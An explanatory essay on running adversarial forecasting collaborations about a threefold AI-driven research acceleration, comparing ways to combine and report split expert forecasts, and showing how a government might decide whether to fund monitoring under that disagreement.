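Suppose an organiser recruits six people who think a threefold acceleration before 2032 is more likely than not, and six who put the probability at 10% or less. The organiser uses the definition of acceleration from the pilot by METR and FRI. A referee with no stake in AI companies runs the process. Both sides get equal reading lists and equal paid time, unlike in the 2023 study. Each side begins by writing the other's case, and the referee lets them discuss cruxes only after each side has approved what the other wrote.

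Three cruxes could have answers by the end of 2028:

- **Research speed with a fixed supply of chips.** An AI company randomly gives some research teams its newest model and others a model from a year earlier, with the same computing power for both. Do the teams with the newest model get from a research question to a convincing result at least 1.5 times as fast? Most sceptics who think chips are the bottleneck would say no.
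- **Month-long projects.** AI systems and human researchers spend a month on the same 20 open-ended problems, with equal computing power. Reviewers, half of them chosen by each side, compare the results without knowing which are which. Do they prefer the AI's work at least half the time? This tests whether AI can decide what to research as well as carry it out.
- **Computing power for a fixed result.** One independent team measures how much less computing power the best public methods need each year to reach a set level of performance. Is progress in 2028 at least twice as fast as in 2027? If the requirement fell 2.5-fold in 2027, it would have to fall 6.25-fold in 2028.

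None of these tests is perfect. If AI and human researchers were exactly equal, AI would still win at least ten of the 20 projects 59% of the time, so a narrow result would mean little. The third test would miss algorithms that companies keep secret. The 2023 study used a more extreme version of that test, in which the computing power needed had to fall 100-fold within a single month. It was one of the best shared cruxes, and both groups treated such a drop as a sign that AI could improve itself. But the threshold is too high for a threefold acceleration, because research could speed up a great deal without producing a drop that sudden.

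Before approving a crux, each person should write down what they would forecast if the answer were "yes" and if it were "no". In the 2023 study, participants gave forecasts only for a "yes", and the researchers calculated the forecasts for a "no". Asking for both would reveal disagreements about what a result means. When participants considered economic growth of more than 15% in a single year, ten thought it would make a catastrophe more likely, eight thought less likely, and four saw no effect. People who disagree in this way could easily start arguing again once the question is answered.

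The next table shows invented forecasts by two participants, Hana and Victor, for the test of research speed. Hana gives "yes" a 60% chance and Victor gives it 20%.

| Probability of a threefold acceleration | Hana | Victor | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the trial | 50% | 10% | 40 |
| If the answer is yes | 65% | 30% | 35 |
| If the answer is no | 27.5% | 5% | 22.5 |

Hana expects an average gap of 30 points after the trial, and Victor expects 25. Using the compromise probability of 38%, the expected gap is about 27 points, so the trial should close roughly a third of the gap, measured in percentage points. Real participants may struggle to find a crux this good, but the calculation takes only a few minutes and can save an organiser from paying for a trial that would change nobody's mind.

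The participants should then commit to their answers publicly. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock et al., 2023) proposes that rival schools of thought negotiate bets with their reputations at stake, and use scorecards to encourage people to honour those bets. The referee would publish Hana's promise to lower her forecast to 27.5% after a "no", and add her new forecast beside it when the trial ended. If she stayed at 45%, she would have to explain why. She might have a good reason, such as a flaw in the trial or other news since, but readers could judge it.

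Before the trial starts, the company also has to promise to publish the result, whatever it is.

This process can reduce disagreements about meanings, because both sides must accept the wording of every test. It can also reduce disagreements about facts by producing new evidence. Of the four methods, it best suits disagreements about causal models, since the tests can target the step where the models differ, such as whether better researchers need fewer experiments. It can help less with disagreements about starting assumptions. If Victor says that even a "yes" on all three cruxes would leave his forecast below 15%, the referee should ask what evidence would raise it further, and publish his answer even if he can't think of any.

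## Combining and reporting the answers of a split panel under deep uncertainty

Every method so far gives the organiser several forecasts, but readers usually want one. In the Delphi example, six experts first put the probability of a threefold acceleration at 2%, 5%, 8%, 20%, 45% and 70%. Three common formulas combine these answers into 25%, 14% and about 16% respectively. Each formula suits a different possible reason for the experts' disagreement.

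### Three formulas for six forecasts

**The mean** is 25%. It is the right answer if exactly one of the six experts has the correct model and the organiser has no idea which, because each expert then has a one in six chance of being right. The forum post *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers such a case, where one expert says 1%, another says 10%, and the reader cannot tell whom to trust. Means also add up to 100% across slow, moderate and rapid progress if each expert's probabilities do, but medians may not. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* gives this as the reason for reporting averages on its scenario question.

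**The median** is 14%, halfway between the two middle forecasts of 8% and 20%. It would still be 14% if the highest forecast were 99% instead of 70%. This insensitivity to extreme answers is useful if they tend to come from people who misread the question, but harmful if they tend to come from the people who know most.

**The geometric mean of odds** is about 16%. The odds of an event with probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*), so 20% becomes 0.25. The organiser multiplies the *n* experts' odds together and takes the *n*th root:

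combined odds = [*p*₁/(1 − *p*₁) × … × *pₙ*/(1 − *pₙ*)]^(1/*n*).

The geometric mean of the six experts' odds is 0.188, which converts to a probability of 0.188/1.188, or about 16%. This method is sensitive to very low and very high probabilities. If the lowest forecast were 0.1% instead of 2%, the result would fall from 16% to 10%, while the arithmetic mean of the probabilities would hardly change. That makes sense if the expert has strong evidence, but not if the expert entered a small number carelessly. A single answer of 0% would make the whole panel's forecast 0%.

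Supporters of the geometric mean of odds also point out that it handles new evidence consistently. Suppose all six experts see a result that they agree is four times as likely if an acceleration is coming as if it is not. With the geometric mean of odds, the panel's forecast rises to 43% whether the experts update before or after the organiser combines their answers. With the mean, it rises to 45% if the experts update first and to 57% if the organiser combines their answers first.

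### Which formula has done best

On questions with known answers, the geometric mean of odds has been slightly more accurate than the mean or the median. Ville Satopää and colleagues found this in 2014 using 69 geopolitical questions and about 1,300 forecasters, and scores on 847 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus show the same ranking. The table shows the average squared error, so lower is better.

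| | All forecasts count equally | Recent forecasts count more |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.130 | 0.116 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.121 |
| Mean | 0.138 | 0.122 |

Giving more weight to recent forecasts helped more than changing the formula for combining them. An organiser should therefore worry more about whether everyone has updated their answers than about which formula to use.

Satopää and colleagues improved their results further by pushing the combined forecast away from 50%, which is called extremising. This can help when forecasters each hold different evidence, because together they know more than any one of them. But it brought no clear benefit on the Metaculus questions, and it can badly distort a split panel's forecast. Raising the six experts' combined odds to the power 2.5, the value used in the Metaculus comparison, would cut their forecast from 16% to 1.5%.

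These results come mostly from ordinary questions with dozens or hundreds of forecasters, so they do not show which formula works best when a panel splits into camps with rival models. The mean is better justified then, because at most one of the models can be right.

### Whether to average rival models at all

Some researchers would not combine such forecasts with any formula. Keith (1996) argued in *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?* that the share of experts who hold a view does not measure the probability that the view is correct. M. Granger Morgan, who has run many expert panels on climate and energy, recommends in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation* showing the range of judgments instead, because a combination of very different models "may not adequately represent anyone's judgment".

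Morgan also warns against feeding combined forecasts into a non-linear model, one in which doubling an input does not double the result. Suppose effective compute normally grows tenfold a year. One expert expects no acceleration over the next two years, which means 100-fold growth, and another expects a threefold acceleration, which means million-fold growth. An organiser who averaged their speeds would assume a twofold acceleration and get 10,000-fold growth, which neither expert expects, while the average of their two results is about 500,000-fold. Running the model separately for each expert avoids the problem.

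Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe have defended combining experts' answers by arguing that policymakers commonly need a single number. Morgan (2015), in *Our Knowledge of the World is Often Not Simple*, replied that policymakers commonly want one, which is different from needing it, and should not "hide behind some mathematical procedure that masks important disagreements". The two sides are closer than this suggests, because Bolger and Rowe had added that combining may be inappropriate when the average represents no expert's view or goes into a very non-linear model.

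*Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting research, explains that an average forecast is never less accurate than the typical expert's, and is more accurate when some experts guess too high and others too low. Diebold (2025), in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, found that when averaging forecasts of growth and inflation, adding more than five to ten forecasters brought little further benefit.

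Both arguments hold for a panel with two camps. Suppose every sceptic gives acceleration a 5% chance because they expect chips to limit experiments, and every optimist gives it 65% because they expect better researchers to need fewer experiments. The table shows the results for panels of ten experts with different proportions of sceptics and optimists.

| Panel | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
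|---|---|---|---|
| 8 sceptics, 2 optimists | 17% | 5% | 10% |
| 5 sceptics, 5 optimists | 35% | 35% | 24% |
| 2 sceptics, 8 optimists | 53% | 65% | 48% |

As Keith's argument implies, the result depends largely on who is invited. Changing the invitations moves the median from 5% to 65%, even though no expert has changed their mind and there is no new evidence about chips. In the evenly split panel, the mean of 35% is 30 points away from every expert's forecast.

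Yet 35% is a better forecast, on average, than that of an expert picked at random. If the acceleration happens, the squared error of the 35% forecast is 0.42, compared with an average of 0.51 for the ten experts. If it does not happen, the errors are 0.12 and 0.21. A decision-maker who finds the two camps equally credible can reasonably use 35% as a betting probability, but should not describe it as what experts believe.

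An organiser can serve both purposes by combining forecasts within each camp and leaving the last step visible. If *w* is the reader's trust in the optimists, then

P(acceleration) = *w* × 65% + (1 − *w*) × 5%.

Readers can then choose *w* themselves instead of accepting one that depends on who answered the invitations.

### Deep uncertainty and the limits of a track record

Under deep uncertainty, experts do not agree on the right model of events or on the probabilities to put in it. By contrast, an insurer that covers a million drivers faces ordinary risk. It doesn't know who will crash, but it has a good model of crashes and plenty of data to estimate how many there will be. Davis and Popper (2019) argue in *Confronting Model Uncertainty in Policy Analysis for Complex Systems* that analysts routinely need to examine uncertainty about the model itself as well as about its inputs. For automated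 AI research, this means asking whether chips limit progress at all, as well as varying the number of chips in the model.

Morgan adds that knowing a subject well does not always make people good at predicting it, particularly when human behaviour determines the outcome. The pace of AI research depends partly on what companies spend and what governments allow, so an engineer may understand the technology and still have little basis for a forecast.

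Past calibration is useful when the process being forecast stays the same. When American weather forecasters give rain a 70% chance, it rains about 70% of the time, according to *Communicating Uncertainty* in Issues in Science and Technology. They have practised on thousands of days governed by the same physics. A threefold acceleration would mean that the process producing AI progress had changed. A forecaster who always predicted growth within its usual range would have an excellent record until the year growth left that range, and nobody could tell from that record that the forecaster would miss the change.

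The outcome can change how much to trust each forecaster, but it will not settle who was right. *Communicating Uncertainty* points out that a single event can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%. Suppose one forecaster gives acceleration a 10% chance, another gives it 60%, and exactly one of them has the right model. By Bayes' rule, if the acceleration happens, the odds in favour of the second forecaster's model rise by a factor of 6 (60/10). If it does not, the odds in favour of the first forecaster's model rise by a factor of 2.25 (90/40).

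| Trust in the 60% forecaster beforehand | If the acceleration happens | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 5% |
| 50% | 86% | 31% |
| 90% | 98% | 80% |

Someone who strongly trusted either forecaster could reasonably keep doing so after a miss, or at least not switch sides completely. The outcome can also mislead, because even if the 60% forecaster has the right model, there is a 40% chance that no acceleration happens and trust moves towards the wrong person. About five independent events of the same kind would usually produce odds of 20 to 1 between these two forecasters, but telling a 20% forecaster from a 25% forecaster would take more than 400 events.

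In 2025, LEAP asked experts whether AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2027. A quarter of them put the probability at 3% or less, and a tenth put it at 44.5% or more. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 favours a forecast of 44.5% over one of 3% by about 15 to 1. But *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that many of the low forecasters cited the prize's rules, which require at least two years between publication and an award. If they thought the question was about the award, their low forecasts are weak evidence of their view of AI.

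### Very large errors in estimates of quantities

Probabilities cannot go above 100%, which limits how far one expert can pull the mean, but an estimate of how many *times* faster research will go has no such limit. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, found that experts' errors on quantities appear to be very fat-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are so frequent that the average may never settle down, however many forecasts are collected. On such questions, adding experts made averaged point forecasts worse.

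Cooke had published results a year earlier from 10,189 forecasts by 698 experts. Averaging the experts' medians was barely more accurate than picking one expert at random. Taking the median of their combined distribution, as in the classical model, worked much better. In the 49 studies of that model, the average error was 1,472 times the true value with averaged medians, 3.8 times with equally weighted distributions and 2.2 times with performance weights. A few huge misses on very small quantities can dominate such averages, so the first figure overstates the typical error from averaging medians.

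*Fat Tails in Human Judgment* analysed more than 169,000 estimates and forecasts from 73 data sets. Large disagreements were clearly more common than a bell curve would predict, but much less extreme than in Cooke's data. The paper suggests averaging the mean and the median as a simple compromise.

Suppose six experts estimate that AI will make research 1.1, 1.3, 1.5, 2, 4 and 50 times as fast. The mean is about 10, the median is 1.75, and the midpoint between them is about 5.9. Someone who plans for 5.9 is preparing for a future that none of the experts described. It is safer to ask each expert for quantiles and combine the distributions, which keeps the small chance of a 50-fold speed-up visible without letting it determine the headline estimate. Cooke found that larger and more diverse panels improved statistical accuracy when forecasts were in this form.

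A combined distribution includes both the uncertainty within each expert's forecast, which made up 49% of the variation across LEAP's questions, and the disagreement between experts, which made up the other 51%. If the experts all agreed on a central forecast, the distribution would still be about 70% as wide, since the square root of 0.49 is 0.7. A chart showing only the experts' medians leaves out the uncertainty within each forecast, while a chart of one typical expert's range leaves out the disagreement.

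### Ways to report the split

For a quantity, the most informative single chart shows the whole combined distribution, with each camp's distribution beneath it. If the camps are far apart, the combined curve may have two peaks. Bordley warns in a 2026 response to Cooke that a best estimate with a margin of error can mislead readers in such cases, because they will picture a single peak in the middle.

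When experts give probabilities, the organiser can publish every answer, or the middle half if the panel is large. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports the middle half for AI Impacts' 2023 survey. The median expert gave a 20% chance that it would be feasible to automate all tasks or occupations by 2048, but a quarter gave less than 1% and another quarter more than 60%. Answers about the automation of all occupations by 2080 or 2100 formed two large clusters, near 0% and near 100%. Adamczewski had very low confidence that the median was better than the mean for this survey, but very high confidence that reports should show the range.

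A range shows how far apart the experts are but not why. Stirling, who has studied and taken part in scientific advice to governments, criticises the assumption that advice is most useful as one definitive interpretation. A report on the six experts could instead read:

> Six experts estimated the probability of a threefold acceleration at 2%, 5%, 8%, 20%, 45% and 70%. The four experts with the lowest estimates expect a shortage of chips to limit experiments. The two with the highest expect better AI researchers to need fewer experiments. We chose the panel to include both views, so the number of experts on each side is not evidence for either.

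The numbers matter as much as the reasons. *Communicating Uncertainty* describes a 1951 American intelligence report that called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". When Sherman Kent, a senior analyst, asked colleagues what probability they had meant by the phrase, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

Reports can also separate what the evidence supports from what nobody knows. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief for CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, proposes this and gives the example of a six-sided die. Someone has seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, so the **belief** in rolling a star is 1/6. The three unseen sides might all have stars too, so its **plausibility** is 4/6. The probability, judged only from the sides seen, is 1/3.

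To apply this to a forecast, an expert divides 100% among evidence for the event, evidence against it and ignorance. The probability is the share for the event divided by the sum of the shares for and against it. An expert who says 20% might mean 20% for, 80% against and no ignorance, or 2% for, 8% against and 90% ignorance. The second split gives a belief of 2% and a plausibility of 92%. A government would probably want to know which split the expert means, because an expert who means the second is saying that research could easily change the forecast.

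Combining such answers is harder, and Lohn describes two rules for doing so when the experts are independent. If a sceptic at 5% and an optimist at 65% both claim no ignorance, Yager's rule counts their conflict as ignorance and gives a belief of 3% and a plausibility of 67%. Dempster's rule removes the conflict and rescales the rest, which gives 9% for both belief and plausibility. Yager's result at least shows that the experts disagree, while Dempster's looks like a confident forecast. Lohn acknowledges that these methods can produce paradoxical results and that none is always best. Organisers can get much of the benefit without either rule by asking Lohn's two extra questions, which are how strong the evidence is that this will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

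### Whether to fund monitoring

Sometimes a decision-maker can leave the dispute unresolved because the same policy does acceptably under every camp's forecast. Suppose a government thinks a threefold acceleration would cause $1 billion of damage if it were unprepared. A $180 million response programme would prevent all the damage if it started now. The government could instead spend $10 million on monitoring AI companies' research and start the programme only if it detects an acceleration, but by then the programme would prevent only 80% of the damage. The table shows total costs, including damage, in millions of dollars.

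| Policy | No acceleration | Acceleration | Expected cost at 5% | Expected cost at 65% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 1,000 | 50 | 650 |
| Monitor, respond if needed | 10 | 390 | 29 | 257 |
| Respond now | 180 | 180 | 180 | 180 |

Monitoring is better than doing nothing if the probability of acceleration is above 10/620, or about 1.6%. All six experts' forecasts are above that. For responding now to be better than monitoring, the probability must be above 170/380, or about 45%. The mean, median and geometric mean of odds all fall between these two thresholds, so the government should fund monitoring whichever of the three it uses to combine the forecasts.

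Monitoring is also the safest choice for a government that won't choose between the camps. It is the cheapest policy under the sceptics' forecast, and it costs $77 million more than the best policy under the optimists' forecast. Responding now could cost $151 million more than the best policy, and doing nothing could cost $470 million more.

The dispute starts to matter if the costs change. If starting the programme now cost only $90 million, but a late start still cost $180 million, the upper threshold would fall to 80/380, or 21%. The mean of 25% would favour responding now, while the median of 14% and the geometric mean of 16% would favour monitoring. The government's decision would then depend on which formula it used to combine the forecasts. It would do better to examine why the experts disagree and whether a quick study of the chip bottleneck could settle the disagreement before the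 money has to be spent.

The example also assumes that everyone agrees about the damage, which is unlikely. In the pilot by METR and FRI, superforecasters doubted that even a threefold acceleration would have extreme effects. If the expert at 2% thinks it would cause only $100 million of damage, doing nothing has an expected cost of $2 million, and monitoring alone costs five times as much. An organiser who wants to inform this decision therefore has to ask each expert about both the probability and the damage, and keep each person's two answers together when calculating the costs.
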